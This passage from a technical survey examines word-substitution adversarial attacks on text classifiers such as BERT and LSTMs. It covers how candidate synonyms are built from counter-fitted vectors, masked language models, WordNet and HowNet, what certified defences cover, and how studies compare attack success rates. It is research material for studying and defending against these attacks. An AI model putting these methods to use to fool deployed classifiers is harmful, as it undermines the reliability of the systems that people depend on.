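They kept the eight neighbours and the distance limit but ruled out repeated replacements, which can take a word far from its original meaning. When they joined every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, and those neighbours to theirs, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, had no neighbours.

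Jia and colleagues also replaced the language-model ranking with a threshold. They reject a replacement if its log probability in context, with up to six words on each side, is more than 5 below that of the original word. With natural logarithms, this permits wording up to about 150 times less probable than the original. The rule checks each swap separately and never scores the whole text, even if it contains 15 swaps.

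The resulting sets include some doubtful synonyms. In altered reviews that fooled a normally trained network, "worst" became "toughest", "bad" became "wicked", and "badly written" became "desperately written". In another review, "I ca n't wait till this comes out" became "I could n't wait unless this comes out".

### How the guarantee works

The proof uses interval bound propagation. For each position, it takes the vectors of all the words in S(x, i) and records the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. These values define a box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. The method then computes each layer's range from the ranges in the layer before, and certifies the text if the correct label still scores highest in the worst case those ranges allow.

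The box usually contains points that don't match any word. If the permitted words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1). The network might fail at that point even if it handles both words correctly. Failure to certify a text therefore does not show that an attack exists.

Training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimise both the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss, and compared them with networks trained normally or on extra texts with random word substitutions. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

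| Training method | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. For the last network, they differ by less than one percentage point, so a better search within the same sets could find hardly any more successful attacks. However, the protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

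*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses the same kind of bounds to verify classifiers against character or synonym swaps. These bounds work best on shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from them for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

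### What the guarantee covers

A certificate covers every combination of swaps from the fixed sets, whatever search method the attacker uses and however many words change. A word outside the sets, such as the ninth-nearest neighbour, a WordNet synonym or a word that BERT proposes, may still defeat a certified model. These certificates also don't cover insertions, deletions or spelling mistakes. On SNLI, they assume that the first sentence of each pair stays the same, because the attacker may change only the second.

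Words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary also have no permitted replacements, so a model could be certified as robust just by relying on them. Jia and colleagues prevented this on IMDB by deleting all such words from the model's input, so their guarantee applies to a classifier that ignores part of the review.

A certificate also does not show that the swaps preserve the correct label. Jia and colleagues rely on the human study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which 92.3% of responses gave the altered reviews their original label. But at most 20% of the words in those reviews were changed, and the certified sets have no such cap. If a set contains a word that changes the correct label, the certificate proves that the model will mislabel the text with that word swapped in.

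Treating too many words as interchangeable can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER, a defence that averages a model's answers over random word replacements, on these grounds. SAFER's replacements form a network that links many unrelated words, and its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. Lists of neighbours easily produce such links, as in the group that contains both "good" and "bad".

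### The same limits in 2025

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, still define the allowed substitutions as a word's eight neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, citing Jia and colleagues. They describe these as neighbours in "the GloVe embedding space" without mentioning counter-fitting. This may be shorthand, but if they used unmodified GloVe vectors, the neighbours would include the antonyms that counter-fitting was meant to remove.

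Their defence uses a growth bound matrix M. The entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change when input coordinate j changes. If a swap moves the input by δ, then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive to small movements in any direction. The penalty needs no list of synonyms, which Bouri and Saoud see as an advantage because they consider it unrealistic to assume that someone building a certified defence knows the attacker's list. But to turn the inequality into a certificate, one still has to know how large δ can be, which depends on the words the attacker may use.

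Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. In their results table, however, 84.3% and the 67.6% for interval bound propagation are the accuracies of two LSTMs under a particle-swarm attack. They measure how often one search failed and don't prove that every search must fail. The genetic attack, which normally uses counter-fitted neighbours, reduced the accuracy of the same defended LSTM to 77.8%.

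## Building candidates with language models

Counter-fitted vectors give a word the same neighbours in every sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an attack using them may replace "poor" with "broke", a synonym of "poor" in a different sense. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, use this example to argue that an attack should choose candidates that suit the whole sentence.

An attack can take its candidate substitutes from a masked language model such as BERT, which ranks the roughly 30,000 words and word fragments in its vocabulary for the target word's position. The ranking depends on whether the attack hides that word first.

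### Mask prediction and reconstruction

In mask prediction, the attack puts a mask marker in place of the original word w. BERT then ranks each candidate s by

P(s | context).

In reconstruction, the attack leaves the word visible, so the ranking becomes

P(s | context, w).

Chiang and Lee ran both methods on a news story with the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". They took 30 predictions for each word and removed punctuation and word fragments. The table shows the first eight predictions they list for three of the words.

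| Word | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Private | google, my, o, a, from, hs, the, 1 | personal, vr, 2012, my, a, from, own, official |
| Team | fund, label, launch, google, team, sponsor, investor, project | firm, one, weekend, partnership, round, team, committee, teams |
| Sets | google, a, from, estimated, first, larsen, the, 1 | reaches, established, announce, places, records, official, announcing, begins |

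Most of the candidates for "Sets" are verbs when the word is left visible, but most are not when it is hidden. Further down the visible-word list, "announces" and "establishes" would both keep the headline's meaning. For "Private", mask prediction produces "google", which makes sense because a Google team could also set a launch date, but it changes what the headline reports.

Reconstruction still produces many bad candidates, such as "vr" and "2012" for "Private". Chiang and Lee found less than one matched-sense synonym per 30 candidates with either method.

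Reconstruction, which leaves the original word visible, keeps more of the original meaning because the context alone rarely determines the word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I like the cat". If the attack hides "cat", "dog" fits just as well, and the remaining words give no reason to prefer an animal that resembles a cat. Leaving "cat" visible can raise the probability of related words.

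Research on lexical substitution, the task of suggesting replacements for a word in a given sentence, supports this. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that BERT did several per cent better when it could see the original word than when the word was hidden. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, also got better results with the word visible. Even so, they found that BERT's top prediction matched a human suggestion in only 38% of cases on one standard test set, after they removed the original word from its predictions.

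Removing the original word matters because it is usually the most probable entry. When Arefyev and colleagues left it in, the share of matching top predictions for their best system, which combined another language model with word vectors, fell from 49.5% to 0.4%. They also note that in reconstruction, BERT often gives nearly all the probability to the original word, which makes the order of the remaining candidates less reliable.

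### Between hidden and visible

Some methods hide the word but still give the model information about it. Arefyev and colleagues tried repeating the sentence, as in "Let me fly away! Let me ___ away!", and this worked surprisingly well with models like BERT. They also tried "Let me fly and ___ away!", which did worse than hiding the word completely. After a verb followed by "and", the model may predict the next action instead of a synonym.

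A method from 2019 partly hides the word by setting random coordinates of its vector to zero. According to *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022), this helped on only one of two test sets. Arefyev and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published results. *LexSubCon* (2021) instead mixes the word's vector with the average vector of its WordNet synonyms, or adds random noise to the vector if WordNet lacks the word.

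Li, Ma and colleagues cite the 2019 method to support leaving the word visible. But that method partially hides the word, so its results are only indirect evidence for leaving it fully visible.

### Which attacks hide the word

BERT-Attack uses reconstruction. Li, Ma and colleagues state that they give BERT the original text without masking the chosen word. This saves time because one run of BERT provides candidates for every position, whereas mask prediction needs a separate run for each hidden word.

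Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, masks a word and takes the language model's top 50 predictions as candidates. It can also insert a new word by placing a mask beside an existing one.

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, also hides the word. Its usual language model is a smaller version of RoBERTa. Besides replacing words, CLARE can insert a word or put a single mask in place of two adjacent words. It has no fixed candidate count and instead keeps every entry z that satisfies

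P(z | masked text) > t and similarity(original text, altered text) > ℓ.

Chiang and Lee give the thresholds as t = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7, and report that an average of 42 entries pass the first. Because probabilities add up to one, at most 199 entries can pass it. The same threshold would work poorly for reconstruction, because if the original word had 99% of the probability, at most one other entry could pass.

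Later papers classify these attacks differently. Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack under mask prediction and BAE under reconstruction, the reverse of how the original papers describe them. Li, Zhang and colleagues also call BERT-Attack a "mask-then-infill" method. One possible cause is that BERT-Attack does use masks at another stage. To decide which words to attack first, it masks each word in turn and measures how much the victim model's score for the correct label falls.

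| Attack | Original word, in the attack's own paper | Original word, in Chiang and Lee | Text used for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Visible | Hidden | Original text |
| BAE | Hidden | Visible | Current altered text |
| CLARE | Hidden | Hidden | Original text |

The mislabelling does not affect Chiang and Lee's measurements of the two methods, but their reconstruction figures apply to BERT-Attack and their mask-prediction figures to BAE. It causes more trouble in a comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, where a version of CLARE that only replaces words succeeded on 66.7% of AG News texts, against 63.4% for BERT-Attack. They attribute the gain to the order in which CLARE attacks words, but the two attacks also use different language models and different ways of getting candidates, so the order may not be the cause.

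The difference shown in the last column of the table affects the search space. BAE predicts candidates from the current text, so an early replacement can change BERT's candidates for a later word. Jia and colleagues found the same problem in the genetic attack. BERT-Attack computes its predictions once, before it changes any words.

### The choice of language model

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE against a BERT classifier on AG News, using three different language models to propose the candidates. The success rates were almost equal, at 79.1% with the small RoBERTa, 79.3% with the standard RoBERTa and 78.4% with BERT. But the texts made with BERT's candidates were less similar to the originals, with an average similarity score of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the small RoBERTa.

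BERT may also be a poor source of substitutes for attacking a BERT classifier. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that TextFooler sometimes beat the word-replacement version of BAE against such a classifier. They suggest that words proposed by BERT may do little to change the internal representations of a classifier built from the same model. Li, Zhang and colleagues conjecture something similar, but neither paper tests the idea directly.

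All these models can propose replacements for words that are missing from a collection of word vectors. In a news story about the government's "cybersecurity chief", TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word was outside its vocabulary. CLARE's candidates included "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption". "Security chief" is close in meaning to the original, but "intelligence chief" refers to a different job.

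### Joining or discarding word pieces

BERT's vocabulary lacks many rare words, so BERT splits them into pieces. A replacement for one piece is usually not a replacement for the whole word. For example, if BERT split "rocketeers" into "rocket" and "eers", changing only the first piece might produce "planeeers".

BERT-Attack handles such a word in three steps:

1. Take the top k predictions for each of the word's t pieces.
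2. Join them in every possible combination, which gives kᵗ strings.
3. Use BERT to compute the perplexity of each combination, a measure of how improbable the model finds it, and keep the k combinations with the lowest values.

Chiang and Lee list k as 48 for BERT-Attack, so a word with two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word with three has 110,592. The perplexity ranking favours strings to which BERT assigns high probability, but a highly ranked string need not be a real word or have the same meaning as the original.

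The simpler alternative is to leave these words unchanged. When Li, Ma and colleagues did so, the accuracy of a BERT classifier under attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp, which lowered the success rate from about 94.7% to 92.6%. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, the success rate fell from about 86% to 83%. The altered texts were also less similar to the originals on average in both datasets, perhaps because the attack had to make worse changes to other words. Joining the pieces therefore seems worthwhile for the attacker, though similarity was scored by a model and not by readers.

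Mask prediction is also limited to words that have their own entry in BERT's vocabulary, because each mask produces one entry. An attack can discard word fragments from the candidate list, as Chiang and Lee did, but it will still miss rarer synonyms that BERT splits into several pieces.

### Removing antonyms and other bad candidates

Antonyms often fit the context, so a masked language model can rank them highly. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good".

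BERT-Attack therefore removes antonyms in sentiment tasks, along with stop words. BAE does the same, though Garg and Ramakrishnan mention the antonym rule only in their appendix. In the main text, they filter candidates by requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 and a matching part of speech. The part-of-speech filter cannot separate "good" from "bad" because both are adjectives. Someone who rebuilt BAE from the main text alone would get a larger search space with more antonyms.

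Both attacks cite Mrkšić and colleagues for the step that filters out antonyms. Counter-fitted vectors do not label antonyms, so the filter presumably rejects candidates that lie too far from the original word. Attacks that use BERT to propose candidates therefore still need the older vectors to remove some of them.

BERT-Attack removes antonyms only on sentiment tasks. On MNLI, it could therefore change "The shop is open" to "The shop is closed", which can completely change the sentence's relation to the one it is paired with. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the majority answer was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, the figures were 90% and 70%. They attribute the larger fall on MNLI to changes in words that the two sentences share. Unfiltered antonyms could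 also have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate the causes.

Some of BERT-Attack's swaps are good. In one film review, BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot" in "to make the story more 'horrible'". "Plot" suits the context better than "level", which PWWS took from WordNet to replace "story". In another review, it changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", which is grammatical but suggests the writer's praise is excessive.

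In CLARE's own tests on AG News, removing the similarity threshold raised the attack's success rate from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the probability threshold instead raised it to 95.7%, but average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and perplexity almost doubled. Without the probability threshold, any vocabulary entry that keeps the text similar enough can become a candidate, whatever probability the language model assigns it.

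Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a filter on counter-fitted neighbours. They added GPT-2, which predicts each word from those before it, to TextFooler and rejected candidates that fitted the context badly. The success rate on Yelp fell from 77.0% to 34.0%, which suggests that many of TextFooler's successes depended on words that did not suit their sentences.

### The return to counter-fitted vectors

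Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, went back to counter-fitted vectors for an attack on models that match images with captions. They object that a masked language model relies only on context, so in "I ___ you" it may predict either "love" or "hate". Their attack changes one word per caption, and its substitution set for a word x is

- every word whose cosine similarity to x exceeds a threshold, if x has a counter-fitted vector;
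- the top k candidates from BERT-Attack's method, if x has no vector.

The objection, however, applies to mask prediction, which relies on context alone. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, so the model uses both the word and its context. It can still propose "hate" for "love", which is why BERT-Attack needs its antonym filter.

The rule also has two gaps. The attack uses BERT only when a word has no vector, so a word that has a vector but no neighbour above the threshold gets no candidates. When the attack does use BERT, it cannot use counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms, because the original word has no vector to compare.

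Liu, Xu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks, but their method also changes the images in new ways, so the overall gain does not show that counter-fitted vectors are the better source of synonyms.

Combining context and word similarity with a fixed formula can reintroduce candidates that fit the wrong sense of a word. Arefyev and colleagues multiplied a language model's probabilities by a score for similarity to the original word's vector. This usually improved the candidates, but for the "can" in "garbage can" it moved "could" and "will" ahead of "bin", because the vector mostly reflected the more common use of "can" as a verb.

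### Prompting a large language model for synonyms

An instruction-following large language model could replace BERT. The attacker would give it the sentence, mark the word and ask for several replacements with the same meaning in that context. For the spaceflight headline, the attacker might ask for ten verbs that could replace "Sets" without changing the headline's meaning. Unlike mask prediction, this method explicitly requests the original meaning, and the answers can include rare words or phrases that have no single entry in BERT's vocabulary.

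A language model explicitly asked for synonyms may still return words that are not synonyms. If it is asked for ten replacements for a word that has only two good ones, it may fill the list with related words. The Chinese HowNet attack carried a similar risk because it always took five replacements. The substitution set may also change with the wording of the prompt, the model version and any randomness in the model's answers. Anyone using this source should report all three and save the sets, so that others can run attacks over the same search space.

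*Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the main comparison of sources discussed here, tested masked language models, counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet, and found higher success rates with the first two. It did not test a prompted model, so it gives neither a success rate nor a validity rate for prompted synonyms, and its figures for BERT cannot be used as estimates for them. A fair test would use the same victim model, search method, candidate count and filters for every source, and then have people label the successful texts.

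## Comparing sources under the same search method

Three studies come close to isolating the effect of the candidate source, because each changes the source while keeping the search method the same. Their rankings conflict. In two, attacks succeed most often with HowNet and least often with counter-fitted vectors. In the third, attacks succeed more often with counter-fitted vectors or masked language models than with HowNet or WordNet. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how many candidates each source supplied.

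### Three sources and three searches

In *Open the Boxes of Words* (2019), Zang, Yang and colleagues first tried HowNet candidates in a genetic attack and reported higher success rates than with word vectors or WordNet. But they also changed how the HowNet attack scored the texts in its population, so the source was not the only difference. They later expanded the paper into *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, which tests every combination of three sources and three search methods.

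The vector candidates follow the rules of the 2018 genetic attack, which uses a language model to keep at most four per word. The WordNet and HowNet candidates have no such limit. The victim models are BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The experiment used correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words and rejected any text with more than 25% of its words changed. The attacks were targeted, which makes success harder on SNLI, which has three labels, than on the film reviews. The table gives success rates as percentages.

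| Source and search | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Vectors, greedy | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| Vectors, particle swarm | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| WordNet, genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
| WordNet, greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
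| WordNet, particle swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| HowNet, genetic (suspect) | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| HowNet, greedy | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| HowNet, particle swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

With both the greedy and particle-swarm searches, HowNet has the highest success rate in every column, followed by WordNet and then the vectors. The gaps are widest on SNLI and narrowest on IMDB, where long reviews give any attack many words to change and success rates approach 100%.

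The table's rows for vectors with particle swarm and HowNet with the genetic search are identical in all six columns. One of them is almost certainly a copying error, because the two attacks produced different texts. Against the BiLSTM on IMDB, the particle swarm attack changed 7.0% of the words and the genetic attack changed 5.3%.

The duplicated figures probably belong to the vectors. Against BERT, the genetic search beats the greedy search on all three datasets when the candidates come from vectors or WordNet. If the HowNet row were right, the genetic search with HowNet candidates would do worse than the greedy search on SST-2 and, by 13 points, on SNLI. The true results for HowNet with the genetic search therefore seem to be missing. The version that Zang and colleagues posted in December 2020, five months after the conference published the paper, still contains the duplicate row.

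HowNet supplied an average of 13.9 candidates per word on IMDB, 11.0 on SST-2 and 12.9 on SNLI. WordNet and the vectors each averaged between 3.1 and 3.6. The attack kept at most four candidates per word from the vectors, so their low average reflects that limit. For "pie" in one SST-2 sentence, HowNet supplied 63 candidates and WordNet supplied none. The vectors supplied six, presumably before the language model reduced them to four.

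HowNet also did better on the automatic measures of quality. Using particle swarm against BERT on SST-2, the attack changed 8.2% of the words with HowNet, 9.2% with WordNet and 11.6% with vectors. Grammar errors rose by 2.0%, 4.7% and 6.7% respectively. An attack with more candidates is more likely to find a single swap that changes the label, so the lower share of changed words may be another effect of HowNet's larger sets.

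### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods with each of three candidate sources to see whether the results held across them. The experiment also shows how much the source matters. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR, using ten search variants with no limit on queries to the victim model.

One of the ten search variants is a plain greedy search. It tries every permitted swap at every position, makes the best one, and repeats this on the new text. TextFooler's version needs less computation because it ranks the words only once. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the plain greedy search in per cent, followed in brackets by the range across all ten variants, including one that changes words in random order.

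| Victim model and dataset | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 39.5 (29.9–47.2) | 63.2 (53.7–74.9) | 93.2 (72.3–96.6) |
| BERT, MR | 20.6 (17.0–21.8) | 59.4 (53.4–65.8) | 78.6 (48.8–82.4) |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.8 (18.3–20.1) | 49.6 (46.2–52.6) | 87.3 (68.4–89.4) |
| LSTM, Yelp | 53.0 (47.4–54.9) | 80.0 (74.6–84.4) | 98.2 (88.3–98.8) |
| LSTM, MR | 38.4 (34.4–39.0) | 74.2 (71.8–76.6) | 87.6 (68.0–89.0) |

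For BERT on Yelp, switching the synonym source from vectors to HowNet under greedy search raises the success rate by 53.7 points. With the source held fixed, switching from the worst search to the best raises it by at most 24.3 points. On SNLI, the corresponding figures are 67.5 and 21.0 points. In every row, the best search with vectors does worse than the worst search with either of the other sources.

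HowNet's lead over WordNet is less consistent across search methods. On MR, when the attack on BERT ranks words by the effect of deleting them, it succeeds on 53.6% of sentences with HowNet and 54.0% with WordNet. When it takes words in random order, it succeeds on 48.8% with HowNet and 53.4% with WordNet. These differences are small for 500 sentences, but HowNet's 19-point lead under the plain greedy search disappears in both cases. One possible reason is that the sentence filter permits only a few HowNet swaps in a short text, so a search that uses them on unimportant words cannot then replace the important ones.

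The search method matters least when there are the fewest candidates to search. With vectors on SNLI, where there are few, all ten variants fall within two points of one another. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) made a related criticism of TextAttack's benchmarks in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, concluding that the tasks were too easy and the filters too strict for meaningful research on attacks.

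### Why the 2020 comparison is unfair to the vectors

Yoo and colleagues required every replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and did not replace stop words. Their other filters varied with the synonym source. One of these filters used BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the vectors BERT gives to their words.

| Source | Minimum similarity between words | Minimum similarity between texts |
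|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.9 (cosine) | 0.9 (BERTScore) |
| WordNet | None | 0.9 (angular similarity, Universal Sentence Encoder) |
| HowNet | None | 0.9 (BERTScore) |

Only the vector candidates had to pass a word-similarity limit, and a cosine of 0.9 is strict. Even the genetic attack's slightly looser limit left almost half of Jia and colleagues' vocabulary without neighbours, so many words in the vector attack must have had no substitutes.

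Yoo and colleagues give two reasons for exempting WordNet and HowNet from the limit. Some words from these databases may have no vector, and curated databases can be expected to supply similar words anyway. The first reason is a practical difficulty, though an attack could still have applied the limit to the words that do have vectors. The second is doubtful for HowNet, because readers gave its candidates the lowest scores in Liu, Cai and Qi's study of Chinese reviews.

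The text filters also differ, even though they all use a threshold of 0.9. Angular similarity is usually defined as one minus the angle between two vectors divided by 180 degrees, so a score of 0.9 means an angle of 18 degrees and a cosine of 0.95. BERTScore is on a different scale. Zhan and colleagues later found that filtering with the Universal Sentence Encoder lowers attack success more than filtering with BERTScore does. WordNet candidates had to pass the Universal Sentence Encoder filter and HowNet candidates the BERTScore filter, so part of HowNet's lead over WordNet may also come from the filters.

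The number of queries gives a rough idea of how many candidates survived. A plain greedy search tries every permitted swap in the text before it makes its first change. On SNLI, a successful greedy attack on BERT needed an average of 7 queries with vectors, 19 with WordNet and 77 with HowNet. A typical text that was successfully attacked with vector candidates therefore had at most about seven permitted swaps across all its words. The average over all texts is probably lower, because the query counts leave out failed attacks, and an attack with no permitted swaps always fails.

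On MR, the averages were 35, 69 and 214 queries. HowNet attacks needed three to four times as many queries as WordNet attacks on these two datasets, close to the ratio of candidates that Zang and colleagues counted. The estimate is rough because an attack that needs several rounds makes more queries with the same number of candidates.

These problems affect any conclusion about sources, but not the comparison of search methods, because the filters are the same within each column of the success table. TextAttack's documentation, citing this study, advises against directly comparing the library's ready-made attacks.

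### An experiment with equal limits

In a 2024 ablation study of the search space, Zhan and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed one component of the space at a time. The victim model was always BERT, fine-tuned separately on three datasets. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was 87.4% on MR, 95.1% on AG News and 92.3% on SST-2.

The comparison used two searches, the plain greedy search and a faster one that ranks words by importance. On AG News it used only the faster search, because the plain greedy search took too long on longer texts. Each result is the average of two runs on 500 randomly selected texts.

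The source experiment compared six sources: counter-fitted vectors, WordNet, HowNet and three masked language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT). Each source was tested with eight values of the candidate count k, from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, which gives 48 search spaces for each dataset and search method.

Further experiments varied the filters:

- For similarity between texts, they tested both the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, with minimum scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The candidate count was 30.
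- For similarity between words, they tested the same six minimum scores with counter-fitted vectors, again with a candidate count of 30.
- They ran attacks with and without a part-of-speech match.
- They ran attacks with no stop-word rule and with each of three stop-word lists, from the language-processing libraries NLTK and spaCy and from TextFooler.

For every setting, the study measured the attack success rate, the number of queries, the number of words changed, the rise in perplexity under GPT-2, the number of new grammar errors, and the similarity of the altered text to the original. People did not judge the texts, so the study provides no validity rates.

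At the same k, attacks with language models or counter-fitted vectors succeeded considerably more often than attacks with WordNet or HowNet, but they needed more queries. Among the language models, RoBERTa required the fewest queries for a similar success rate. Zhan and colleagues plot the results for each source without printing the rates, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

The sources rank differently on the quality measures. WordNet and counter-fitted vectors raised perplexity much more than HowNet and the language models did. RoBERTa's candidates added the fewest grammar errors, and some altered texts had fewer errors than the originals. HowNet attacks changed fewer words than WordNet attacks, as in the earlier results, and kept the texts more similar to the originals. Zhan and colleagues therefore used HowNet for their standard search space for inconspicuous attacks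 and RoBERTa for the one meant for high success rates.

They also argue that the search space has a much greater effect than the search method. Yoo and colleagues' 2020 results fit this claim, but some of Zang and colleagues' results do not. Against BERT on IMDB, switching from greedy search to particle swarm added 31.1 points with vectors and 18.2 with HowNet, while switching from vectors to HowNet under particle swarm added only 5.1. Which matters more depends on how different the search spaces are and how good the weaker search method is.

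Zhan and colleagues chose BERT because their experiments needed many altered texts and their computing resources were limited, but they expect their conclusions to hold for other models. The other two studies attacked only LSTMs and BERT. None of the three therefore measures how large the gaps between sources are for a newer classifier.

### How many candidates each source supplied

Equal values of k don't guarantee equal numbers of candidates, because k is only an upper limit. The number that a word receives is

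min(k, number available).

Suppose HowNet has 24 candidates for one word and none for another. With a limit of k = 10 candidates per word, HowNet provides 10 for the first word and none for the second, an average of five. Counter-fitted vectors with no minimum similarity provide 10 for each word. At k = 50, the averages are 12 for HowNet and 50 for the vectors.

This seems to have happened in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. When they raised k, success rates and query counts rose significantly for attacks with language models but hardly changed for attacks with WordNet and HowNet. They suggest that the two databases had run out of substitutes. This is a little puzzling for HowNet, because they say they chose the words with the most similar sememes, and a ranking by similarity could supply any number of words. Presumably they ranked only a limited list of matches.

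The supply of vector candidates differs most between the studies:

| Study | Vectors | WordNet | HowNet | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | At most 4, average 3.3–3.4 | Average 3.1–3.6 | Average 11.0–13.9 | HowNet |
| Yoo and colleagues | Very few, because of the 0.9 limit | More than vectors | About 3–4 times WordNet | HowNet |
| Zhan and colleagues | Up to 80 | All available, up to k | All available, up to k | Vectors and language models |

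In each study, the source with the most candidates has one of the highest success rates. The studies rank the sources differently mainly because counter-fitted vectors supplied the fewest candidates in one design and as many as the limit k allowed in another.

An additional experiment by Zang and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the genetic search but loosened the limits on the vectors, admitting 20 neighbours within a distance of 1 and letting the language model keep 10. The table shows success rates against BERT.

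| Candidates, with genetic search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, at most 4 | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Vectors, at most 10 | 93.5% | 83.5% | 62.9% |

The vectors did worse than WordNet on every dataset with at most four candidates, but better on every dataset with at most 10. The same reversal occurred against the BiLSTM. The ranking of the two sources therefore depended on settings that a paper might mention only in an appendix. The extra successes also came with a lower validity rate, which fell from 74.5% to 56.5% on SST-2 against BERT.

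The number of candidates does not fully explain the differences in success rate. In the original grid, WordNet and the vectors supplied almost the same number per word, yet WordNet had the higher success rate in all 18 comparisons, by up to 12 points. One likely reason is that WordNet candidates can belong to the wrong sense of a word and so disrupt the sentence more. In one altered text, a married couple "puzzle their pictures taken", because WordNet lists "puzzle" with "get" in the sense of baffling someone. In another, "reading the phone book" becomes "take the phone book", although "read" and "take" are synonyms only when someone is studying a subject. The vector candidates were limited to close neighbours and then selected for how well they fitted the context, which would remove some swaps of this kind.

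Extra candidates also seem to add less once a set is large. In their first paper, Zang and colleagues compared HowNet with a Chinese thesaurus on restaurant reviews and pairs of questions. HowNet supplied an average of 70 candidates per word and the thesaurus six, but the success rate was only 6 to 11 points higher with HowNet. Part of this gain may come from the new scoring rule in the HowNet attack.

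The missing row in the grid would have helped to separate the effect of the number of candidates from that of their quality, because HowNet's 11 to 14 candidates are fairly close to the loosened limit of 10 for the vectors, and both attacks used the genetic search. A cleaner experiment would attack only words for which every source has at least three candidates after filtering, and use three from each source.

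## Choosing how many candidates to admit and how similar they must be

The comparisons of candidate sources disagreed mainly because they gave each source a different number of candidates. An attack controls that number with two settings, the candidate count k and a word-similarity limit.

Suppose a word has six neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.875 and 120 with at least 0.5. If the minimum similarity is 0.875, the word gets six candidates whether k, the maximum number of candidates, is 8 or 50. If the minimum is 0.5, it gets 8 candidates when k is 8 and 50 when k is 50. Changing one setting may therefore have no effect until the other changes too.

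### The settings of well-known attacks

Zhan and colleagues list the settings of 11 attacks, including four not yet mentioned in this report. TextBugger (2019) combines misspellings with word swaps. The faster genetic attack is Jia and colleagues' version of the 2018 genetic attack, with a quicker language model. Wang, Jin and He published the improved genetic attack in 2019, and Yoo and Qi published A2T in 2021 for training more robust models.

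| Attack | Candidate source | k | Minimum word similarity | Figures from the attack's paper or TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Counter-fitted vectors, plus misspellings | 5 | None | TextAttack: 5 |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | 0.5 | Paper: 8, then at most 4; Euclidean distance up to 0.5 |
| Faster genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | 0.5 | Paper: 8; Euclidean distance up to 0.5 |
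| A2T | Counter-fitted vectors, BERT | 20 | 0.8 | |
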